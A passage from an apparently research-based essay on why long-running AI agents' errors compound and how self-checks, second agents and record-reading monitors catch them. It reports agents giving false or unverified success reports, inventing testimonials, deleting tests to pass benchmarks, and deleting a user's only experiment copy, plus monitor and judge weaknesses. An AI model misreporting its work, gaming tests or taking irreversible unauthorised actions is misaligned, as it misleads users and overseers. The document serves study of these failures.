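*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery more directly. Two language models marked errors in 1,259 runs on websites and desktop programs, and three researchers checked every annotation. An error counted as recovered once the record showed that the agent had removed it or worked around it without outside help. Agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, typically within two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one recovery took 78 steps.

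No single value of c fits this pattern. With c = 0.3, half of all errors would disappear within two steps, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 would last for 20. In the actual runs, nearly half the errors were still there at the end. Some of those runs may have ended just before a correction, but a likelier explanation for most of the remaining errors is that agents correct some errors almost at once and rarely correct others.

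How often an agent recovers from its errors also depends on the model. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.74% of its wrong steps, though on different tasks and with a different judge.

### Models that repeat their own errors

Errors can also raise e, the chance of a new error. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that requires no planning or knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it is given one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

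The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, which could have been because the context grew longer or because it contained their own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote each model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, the largest models were almost perfect, so the length of the context barely reduced their accuracy. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models became. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suspect that it comes from pretraining, which trains models to continue a text in the way it has been going.

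Larger models were just as susceptible to errors in their history. But versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Asking models without this training to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its total correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. A model that correctly adds 5 to a wrong total is marked correct for that turn, though its new total is still wrong. Reasoning stopped old errors from causing new ones, which keeps e low, but the test does not show that reasoning raised c.

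Deleting all but the most recent turns also reduced self-conditioning. That works when the task is to keep a running total, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. But an agent that deletes old messages may lose the rejection that would have corrected its false belief.

To see whether real agents do the same, the researchers searched other people's notes on failed runs for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. They estimate that this happened in 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on a shopping test, and 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. They admit that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and today's leading agents reason before they act, so this simple sort of self-conditioning may be a smaller problem now.

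### Why notes make errors last

Reasoning offers less protection once a false belief is in the agent's notes. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue for hundreds of hours in a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. The harness replaced the record of the agent's actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. It also kept a list of the agent's goals in the agent's context.

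At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way, and the player has to buy him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which does not exist in the original. The model apparently knew the remakes from its training. It several times became convinced that it needed the Tea and spent many hours looking for it.

The report calls the general problem *context poisoning*. Misinformation about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and summaries, and often takes a very long time to undo. In one example, the agent planned to walk in and out of a house, hoping that a guard would move. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and tried to point out hallucinations, but according to the report, this critic also caused some fixations.

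For a second run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. It then avoided several of the earlier hallucinations, though according to the report, the instruction may also have kept it from using some useful knowledge. The instruction addressed how false beliefs arise but did not help the agent correct the false beliefs it still formed.

A false belief is less likely to be corrected once it is in the agent's notes. The summary usually replaces the observation that could have exposed the error. The agent rereads the note at every step, and if it corrects one copy of the belief, another can bring it back. The belief can also lead the agent away from evidence against it, since an agent looking for Tea has little reason to try the vending machine.

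Frequent summaries can therefore turn brief errors into lasting ones. With e = 0.01 and c = 0.2, an agent has a false belief only 5% of the time. But if the harness records the agent's current belief in a summary every 100 steps, there is a 39% chance that at least one of ten summaries preserves a false belief.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) provides experimental evidence that a false note can by itself worsen an agent's performance. The agents learned about a game world by writing text files. One agent wrote that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent was among the worst tower builders in its group. When the researchers erased every mention of the belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. An agent that follows such a note rarely tries placing a block, so it has little chance to discover that placing works.

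Contradiction from the environment does not always correct a false belief either. In *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), researchers gave agents in a simulated world a single false statement. The agents that accepted it made 5,455 attempts that depended on it, all of which failed, yet they still believed it all week. Agents that distrusted the source did not accept the statement and made no such attempts. A false belief that the agents had formed themselves caused nearly as many failed attempts per run, so the problem was not limited to beliefs that came from others.

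An agent can also mistake its own placeholder data for fact if its notes stop identifying the data as invented. AI Digest runs the AI Village, where agents from several developers pursue open-ended goals using their own computers, the internet and a shared chat. When o3 got stuck creating a Twitter account there, it proposed a made-up name and password. AI Digest suspected that o3 would forget such data was invented as its memory was compressed, and on checking found that it did this far more than the other agents. In another case, o3 couldn't find the data it wanted, so it stored some in its memory under the label "synthetic". If a later summary dropped that label, o3 could no longer tell from its memory that the data was made up.

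### From a refusal to "deploying globally"

The best-documented case of a false belief growing as it passed between agents also comes from the AI Village. The agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and four Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, sending separate refusals to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

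Opus 4.1 understood the reply from the charity Heifer. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and took this as proof that Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof". The claim then grew over dozens of emails to other organisations.

| Agent | What it claimed about Heifer |
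|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested how fast it loaded (o3 had done that test) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and one or two more charities were joining |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had highlighted the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | At first, a mixture of the refusal and the "social proof"; later, that Heifer had "validated" the tool and was "deploying globally" |

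Opus 4.1 kept a memory file that the harness included in every prompt. The file contained both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, with nothing to reconcile them. AI Digest found no stated intention to lie in any of the Claude agents' reasoning, and suggests that Opus 4.1 held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

The case shows how a message from one agent can override another agent's correct observation. Sonnet 4.5's claim reached Opus 4.1 as a colleague's report, and Opus 4.1 had no particular reason to doubt it. Opus 4.1 had the charity's reply in its notes, but nothing prompted it to check the claim against that reply. After several agents had repeated the claim, it may also have seemed to have several sources, although they had all taken it from Sonnet 4.5.

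Passing on an error can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also exaggerated when they later promoted a puzzle game to journalists, with no misleading message to start from. Most began truthfully and started making false claims after about five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used the game, and Sonnet 3.7 included invented testimonials. Self-conditioning could explain the gradual drift, as each email built on slightly exaggerated earlier ones. But random errors would sometimes have made the tool or the game sound worse, and AI Digest's examples all make them sound better. That fits the view that training rewards the appearance of success.

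Together, the agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, most of which contained false statements. They had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. AI Digest has since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

Other researchers simulate this kind of spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) starts from a single false claim and tracks how likely each agent is to adopt it. A group has reached *false consensus* when overall adoption stays above a set threshold for several rounds. By then, correcting one agent achieves little, because it will hear the claim again from the others. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents also publish what they believe, and other agents later find it through search. An agent that searches the web to check a claim may therefore be reading what other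 agents published because they believed it.

### Where failed runs first go wrong

If errors compound, the error behind a failed run should often occur well before the failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in 95 failed runs by groups of agents. It typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run and became visible only after another two thirds of the run.

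In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record, such as a tool output or a message from another agent, contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. When agents responded to a problem, they usually retried or made a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

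Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of looking him up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent its question to somebody else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, which was reasonable given its false belief that it had asked the right person.

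All of these runs failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents use such evidence in time. An AI model annotated the runs, and no human checked its reliability. In the cases where both the model and an independent human labeled the original error, their labels were within one step of each other 59% of the time. When they differed, the model usually chose an earlier step.

An agent's first mistake may not be what makes a run fail. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from various points in failed software repairs to estimate the chance of success from each point. Four AI judges had marked the first mistake in the same runs, but for 66% of their labels, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step. The agent could probably still have corrected some of those mistakes, and some runs may have been doomed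 from the start.

Rahman and colleagues, who relied on human labels, likewise found that about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point and that the failure built up gradually. By contrast, when agents that write research reports fail, their first errors cluster near the beginning and end of the run, according to *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). A late error has little time to compound before the run ends, and the agent has little time to correct it.

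### Which errors compound and which agents correct

The clearest difference between runs that recover from a false belief and runs that don't is whether the environment exposes the error. In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents repairing software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of those tasks, because a failing test or an error message revealed what they had missed. On terminal tasks, where feedback was poorer, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. When nothing had visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven, which limits how much self-checks can help them recover. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, most agents likewise recovered from explicit errors eventually, but they forgot steps whose omission triggered no message.

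A mistake about a missing file is usually short-lived, but a false belief that a refund went through, a charity endorsed a tool or a colleague received a message can last for the rest of the run. Such a belief compounds if the agent writes it into a summary, tells another agent or bases a plan on it, because each of these creates another copy or consequence to correct.

Partial correction often isn't enough. In Duan and colleagues' runs, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of recovery, since agents are more likely both to recover from errors and to succeed on easy tasks. But it is consistent with the surviving part of the original argument, that a single uncorrected error can make a long task fail.

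Returning to an earlier state helps with some lasting errors. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching copies of the agent's context and its environment, so the agent can go back to before the error with information from its failed attempt. This raised success rates across several models and harnesses. The information is probably important, because Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state alone would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping.

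Correcting a false belief does not undo an irreversible action. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. The researchers' safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of which were irreversible. The Gemini CLI agent concluded that it had lost its user's files, but by then it could not recover them.

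The original formula applies again to irreversible actions, because the agent can't recover from them. An agent with e = 0.01 and c = 0.2 holds a false belief during about 48 of every 1,000 steps. If it takes an irreversible action on one in 50 of those steps, the chance of at least one such action in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.98^48, or about 62%. Faster correction lowers that chance, but it still approaches 100% over a long enough job.

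## Can an agent check its own work?

In most of the recorded cases, one more look at the environment would have exposed the agent's false belief, and an agent can often take that look itself. A *self-check* is any verification an agent does of its own work. The agent can either reread its record, including its reasoning, the tool outputs and its draft report, or make a new observation, for example by running the program, reopening the file or looking up the payment.

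Rereading helps when the agent overlooked evidence that was already in its context. If the refund agent had read the rejection again, it might have corrected its message. Rereading can't supply evidence that never arrived. Suppose the payment system did not reply at all, and the agent still gives success a probability of 0.95. The record contains nothing new, so under the rule of Kaelbling et al. the probability should stay at 0.95 however often the agent rereads it. Now suppose the agent looks up the payment and finds none, which happens after 2% of successful refunds and after every failed one. The probability of success falls to

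0.95 × 0.02 ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.28

Rereading can also strengthen an error. An agent that has written "refund issued" in its reasoning, notes and draft report will find three statements that the refund went through, all based on one guess. It also rereads the evidence with the same expectations that caused the first misreading.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

Early research on self-correction mostly studied models rereading their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models a question, told them to review their answer for problems, and had them answer again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the researchers compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as the model was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

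| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of review | Review stopped at the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

A little arithmetic shows why review is risky for a model that is usually right. If a is the share of first answers that are right, r the chance that a review repairs a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one, accuracy changes by

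(1 − a) × r − a × s

GPT-4 answered 95.5% of the mathematics problems correctly before reviewing its work, so a review improves accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than 21 times the share of right answers it spoils. If the review stops once an answer is correct, it cannot spoil any right answers and can only help. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

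Debate between copies of a model did not solve the problem either. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds, producing nine responses, they got 83.0% of the mathematics questions right. A majority vote among nine separate answers was right on 88.2%.

These results come from models that developers have since replaced. Today's leading models reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI's work on confessions suggests that training can make a model's review of its own answer more accurate. The models in the 2023 study also had no environment to consult, whereas a coding agent can run its program.

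### Agents that test their own code

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench. Writing more tests was not associated with solving more problems. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the problems, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one in 97.6% of its runs and solved 63.4%.

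The researchers then told two models to write new test files and two others not to.

| Model | Instruction | Problems solved, before and after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

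None of the differences in problems solved is statistically significant, though the data are consistent with a true drop of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi. Agents that wrote no new test files could still run the project's existing tests or try a quick command, so the experiment doesn't show that checking is useless.

The contents of the agents' tests may explain part of the result. A test can contain *assertions*, which stop the program with an error if a condition does not hold, or it can print values for the agent to read. All five models whose tests Chen and colleagues analysed printed values more often than they asserted conditions. On problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print statements and 5 assertions. If an asserted condition is false, the program stops regardless of what the agent expects, but the agent has to notice a wrong printed value itself. An agent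 that misreads tool outputs can therefore misread its own tests too.

Tests help in some systems. *REAgent* (2026) describes a system that generates tests as part of a structured process for repairing software. It found that even imperfect tests can substantially improve results, and that the tests became more accurate as the system revised them.

Coding agents seem to run tests routinely when a project has them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable tool calls. The study also confirmed 13 exaggerated claims of success, but that count covers four agents, so it does not show that any of these claims followed a test run.

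### 886 sessions at Anthropic

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reviewed a sample of 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version. Claude screened the transcripts, using one prompt to find clear problems that seemed fixable and another to find mistakes that a competent employee would not make. Anthropic then grouped the problems and found that in 41 cases (4.6%), the model had stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 (1.8%), it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 3 (0.3%), it had invented important details that it never observed.

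These frequencies are rough because a Claude model did the screening and could find only problems that left a trace in the transcript. Anthropic was looking for evidence that the model falls short of human researchers, so it chose its published examples partly for their severity. It did not measure how often its employees make the same mistakes.

In the first example, a user had just launched a change affecting Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that sort requests into categories, and asked the agent to watch for problems. After about six minutes, the agent reported that the release looked healthy. An hour later, it still saw no reason to turn the change off. But it had searched the logs for only one kind of error, while 77,000 errors of another kind accumulated under different names.

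The agent's next check was also too narrow. It estimated that the incident had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests, but the true number was about a million. It had counted a log entry that requests normally produce when they finish, so it missed requests that hung until someone gave up on them. Later it blamed the release for an alert that had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change took effect. The main agent had passed on this claim from a helper agent, which had included the time. When the user asked whether it was sure, a comparison of the two times showed that the claim was wrong.

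In another session, a user asked the agent to rebuild a revenue report after changes to the automated process behind it. The agent checked the code without running it, validated the layout of the steps, and simulated the permissions. It then told the user that the work was "verified end-to-end", although it had not run the process as it was supposed to. The user ran the process immediately, and it failed with an error. The agent acknowledged that it had relied on offline checks and that a real run would have caught the fault.

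In the security case, a user was looking for bugs in a new feature for storing credentials, such as access tokens, in vaults. One question was which token the software would use if two vaults contained tokens with the same name. The agent created a test session to find out, but did nothing in it. Its report nevertheless stated that the choice was "indeterminate", and that one customer's requests could therefore use another customer's credentials. When the user asked whether there was any proof, the agent opened the test session and found no activity. It admitted that "*we never looked*", although "indeterminate" implied an observation.

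The agents were evidently able to do the checks they had skipped, since they found their errors once a user doubted them or a run failed. These cases resemble the version of Huang and colleagues' experiment that used the correct answers, because something outside the agent had shown it where to look. An agent that checks its work only when a user doubts it is of little help to users who don't suspect a mistake.

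Other Claude models behaved similarly to Mythos 5. Anthropic's card for the older Claude Opus 4.8 gives five examples of the model's shortcomings, two of which involve skipping an easy check. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the later Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

### Skipped, too narrow or misreported

The agent that wrote the security report skipped its test. The agent watching the release did check, and accurately reported that it had found none of the errors it searched for, but its check was too narrow to support the word "healthy". The revenue agent ran offline checks, which passed, but skipped the run that would have justified "end-to-end".

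An agent can also run a suitable check and misreport the result. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and bad formatting. The agent kept only the output lines containing "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print this summary alongside error messages, so the line meant only that the tool had finished.

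An agent can run a sound check on the wrong version of its work. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent sent out a repair and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the older version, which was still running. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which agents build other agents, describes a similar case. GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its final program produced the required reports in both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

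Yang and colleagues took their cases from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

- 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, for example by treating a partial test as proof that a whole feature worked
- 13.3% misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check
- 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation
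- 8.3% credited work or evidence to the wrong source, component or version

Some claims fall under more than one heading. The first group is probably over-represented, because users discover a broken feature when they try to use it but may never notice that an agent misread a successful test.

Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of a separate sample of 435 work reports. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 1.8%, because Yang and colleagues examined every claim and counted even minor discrepancies, whereas Anthropic searched for mistakes that would surprise or concern a colleague. The agents and their users also differed.

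Cleaning up after a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. A one-minute check of every report would therefore save agent time if it prevented such a cleanup in more than about one report in 13. This estimate leaves out the user's own time and any harm done before the user noticed.

### Evidence for every claim

Yang and colleagues propose that an agent claiming success should state which version the claim concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and what remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent repaired a plugin that made a program hang on startup. It tested the plugin alone, with a stand-in for the real program, and told the user that the program should start normally. The program hung again on the user's next attempt. Under the proposed rule, the agent would have reported that the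 plugin had started in an isolated test and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program, so the user would have known what to test.

This rule makes a skipped check easy to notice, because the agent has no record to attach. It works less well when the agent misreads a result. Yang and colleagues think showing the Biome line beside "All clean" would have exposed the error, but many readers would probably also take "No fixes applied" for good news. An agent that can invent a tool output could also invent this record, so the harness should copy it from its own log instead of letting the agent retype it.

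*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) applied a mechanical version of the rule to ten claims of completed repairs in a live system with several agents. The check looked for the code the agent had named and for a place where the program used it. Four claims failed, two of them because the agent had given the wrong location. An agent may still have made a repair despite giving the wrong location, and code that exists and runs may still not solve the problem. The failure rate means little because it comes from only ten claims in one system.

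Strict rules for checking claims also reject some true ones. In one report that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent wrote that a standard installation command had created a file. The file had been missing before, the command had succeeded, and that command normally creates the file. Their automatic checker still flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. If developers penalise every unsupported claim, agents may also learn to leave real progress out of their reports.

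Checking only claims of completion would take less work than checking every report. In *AgentSWE*, the record did not support nine reports, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. With only 21 reports, the true error rate for such admissions could still be as high as about 13%.

### Tests fixed in advance

An agent that writes its tests after its program can easily choose tests that the program passes, without intending to cheat. If the agent has misunderstood the specification, its tests will contain the same misunderstanding as the program, and the program will pass them.

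Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had a separate agent write tests from the specification before seeing the program. They then froze those tests and let the agent add others after reading the code. Of the planted faults that this agent detected, counting each fault once per run, the early tests alone caught 27, the later tests alone caught 7, and both sets caught the other 186. Sion and April had also deliberately left five gaps in one specification. Agents that wrote tests first raised some of them, while the agent that built the program raised none.

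This approach requires somebody to write a precise specification before work starts. If the building agent can see the tests, it may also aim to pass them instead of meeting the specification. Sion and April summarise two benchmarks that show this problem. On SpecBench, leading coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests on large tasks but failed hidden tests that combined several features, and some of their programs had memorised the test inputs. ImpossibleBench gives agents tests that contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating, and some agents deleted the tests.

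Agents don't always tamper with tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* searched 504 steps and found no test that an agent had marked to be skipped, and no case where an agent's version of the tests passed while the originals failed. But making tests impossible to change is a stronger safeguard than telling an agent not to change them. Sion and April hid the frozen tests from the agent building the program and gave it only counterexamples, each with the input, what the program did and the requirement it broke.

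### A second agent with a fresh context

A second agent that has not seen the first agent's reasoning does not start with the first agent's assumptions. In Sion and April's main experiment, one copy of Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, such as a room-booking system, and wrote tests for them. A second copy with a fresh context then wrote its own tests. The researchers planted 46 faults, one at a time, in correct versions of the services, and repeated the experiment five times. The first copy's tests detected 85.1% of the faults, and the second copy's tests detected 95.4%.

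Most of the extra detections involved behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. For example, a label that prevents duplicate payments had to belong to the user, so that it would still work after the user logged out and back in. The builder always programmed this correctly, but its tests never detected two faults that the researchers planted to tie such items to a single login session. The second agent's tests did so in 6 of 10 attempts.

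The fresh context may not explain all of the improvement. The second agent used about 126,000 additional tokens per service, and the builder did not get the same number to extend its own tests. Huang and colleagues had raised this objection to debates between models, which did better than a single answer but worse than a vote among the same number of responses. The builder also never misread the specification, so the experiment could not show whether a second agent catches misreadings.

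GPT-5.5, a model from a different developer, detected 85.1% of the faults as the second agent, which was no better than the builder did. It used little more than half as many tokens as the Claude tester. With only one model from each company, the result can't separate a difference in ability from the value of a different background.

The main drawback was false alarms. All the programs were correct, yet the second agent's tests would have blocked the release of 14 out of 15. Six of these blocks came from a mistake in the researchers' harness, which ran many tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program. One builder agent worked this out, explained the fault and left its code unchanged. With the harness fixed, the tests would still have blocked 8 of the 15. Some of these tests required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with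 characters that the software could not encode. Because no program was faulty, the experiment does not show how many bad releases such a system would stop.

While building whole applications, Anthropic also found that making a separate tester agent sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own work. Early versions of the tester still tended to try the obvious functions and miss subtler bugs. With Claude Opus 4.6, a later and more capable model, the builder agent could do more tasks reliably alone, and on those the tester added cost without much benefit.

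The tester remained useful on harder jobs. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it tried the record button and found that it switched on and off but recorded nothing. An agent that only reread the code might have missed this. But Claude cannot hear, so the tester could not tell whether the music sounded right.

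## What can a monitor that reads the record catch?

A shop that cannot look up every payment can use a *monitor*, a separate program or model that reads the record of each run and flags the runs an employee should examine. The record contains what the agent did, what the tools returned and what the agent told the customer. The monitor does not check the environment itself, so it can catch a false report only if something in the record reveals the error.

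### 616 false successes

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (June 2026), Laksh Advani tested how well monitors find false successes. Most of the data came from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to the benchmark's check of the final state, 1,730 of these runs failed.

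Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's last message for certain phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of success. "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as admissions of failure. Advani labeled a run a false success if the message had a claim but no admission, an honest failure if it had an admission but no claim, and ambiguous if it had both or neither.

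| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. False successes made up about one in ten of all runs in the airline and retail tasks and one in 270 in telecom.

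In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also see the state, so the agent cannot easily convince the customer that a phone with no signal works. Advani suggests that this kind of independent check may reduce false successes, but does not claim to have shown this, because only one set of tasks had this feature and it produced just 15 false successes.

The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. A higher share doesn't mean that a model misleads customers more often, because a model that seldom fails can have a high share and still make few false reports. The share may also depend on which tasks a model fails, since one that failed mostly on telecom tasks would have a low share.

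The other data came from AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, and from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. An AppWorld agent ends its run by writing "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani did not have to interpret wording. Agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. Advani left out two agent designs that never wrote "fail". On the study's figures, the two remaining designs declared success 2,014 times, and about 71% of those declarations were wrong. When agents failed, they declared success more often on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%).

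### True sentences in failed runs

An agent can fail a task and still report truthfully what it did. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a lamp, but the agent takes it back for a refund and writes "your refund has been processed". The run fails because the database contains no exchange. The phrase search then labels it a false success, although the agent's statement is true and its mistake was about what the customer wanted.

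A human reviewed 200 of the tau2-bench labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. But the reviewer was classifying how the agent had closed the conversation, so the agreement shows only that the phrase search classifies messages accurately. Finding out how many of the claims were false would require comparing each one with the database. The AppWorld labels are better evidence of false claims, because "success" there refers to the whole task and the failed evaluation contradicts it.

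### Why the judge models did badly

Advani used five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) to judge whether the agent had completed the task in tau2-bench runs, with a confidence score for each verdict. Advani then measured how well these scores separated false successes from real ones. The best AUROC was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. Checklists and turn-by-turn reviews made little difference. Even with the full task specification, including the expected actions, the best judge reached only 0.63.

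Advani attributes this to the agents' wording. Three of the judges rated runs that ended with claims of success 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended with admissions. Some difference is reasonable, because an agent that says it could not do a job usually hasn't done it. Removing the closing message is a better test of the explanation. When Advani did this, Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.58 to 0.64 and o3-mini from 0.48 to 0.55, but DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse, and no judge became reliable. Confident wording can account for only part of the problem, because the judges also failed to find the error in the rest of the record.

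The conditions may have made this harder. The standard instructions told the judges to return only a verdict, which left those without built-in reasoning little room to work through a long conversation. Advani also describes cutting each tool output to 300 characters when turning runs into text. If the judges received that version, some of the evidence was missing. All five models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

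On AppWorld, the best judge reached 0.54, but this score is almost useless as a measure of its ability. The judges were again asked whether the agent had completed its task, and all 200 runs in the test had failed. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and so would not have separated the false successes from the honest failures.

### Detectors that count words

Advani also trained much simpler detectors. They count the words and pairs of words in a text, give more weight to those that occur in few texts, and learn which ones are associated with false success. One such detector reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks absent from the training data, and 0.94 when the training data included other runs of the same tasks. The detector takes about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

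These scores may be too high, because the closing message was used both to label the runs and as input to the detectors. A run could count as a false success only if its last message contained a phrase such as "has been", while a real success could end with any wording. A detector can therefore rule out many real successes without any evidence about the refund. Advani tried to exclude this problem by hiding the closing message, and the AUROC fell only from 0.934 to 0.924. However, both figures are close to the score for familiar tasks, where a detector can learn which tasks agents often fail. A stricter test would hide the closing message and use unfamiliar tasks.

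For AppWorld, the detector used only the sequence of calls the agent had made, and it reached 0.95. But it was predicting whether an agent that had failed would write "success" or "fail", which the database already records. The score doesn't measure how well it separates false successes from real ones. The patterns it found are still informative. Agents that falsely declared success had often only read data, for example by listing payments repeatedly, while agents that admitted failure had often tried to place the same order several times.

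The detectors also transferred poorly between domains. One trained on airline tasks and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.69. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, adding 50 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised this to 0.79, and adding 100 raised it to 0.83. If 7% of a shop's runs were false successes, it would have to check about 1,400 runs to find 100 of them.

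A small experiment suggests how much the detector depends on what it has seen before. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to claim success, turning them into false successes. The detector rated only 10 of them as more likely to be false successes than real ones. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 rewritten runs, so they apparently still recognised the other 34 as failures. Advani presents the two results as similar weaknesses, but the detector was right to change its verdict, since the rewriting had turned honest failures into false successes.

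### Reviewing 100 runs out of 1,000

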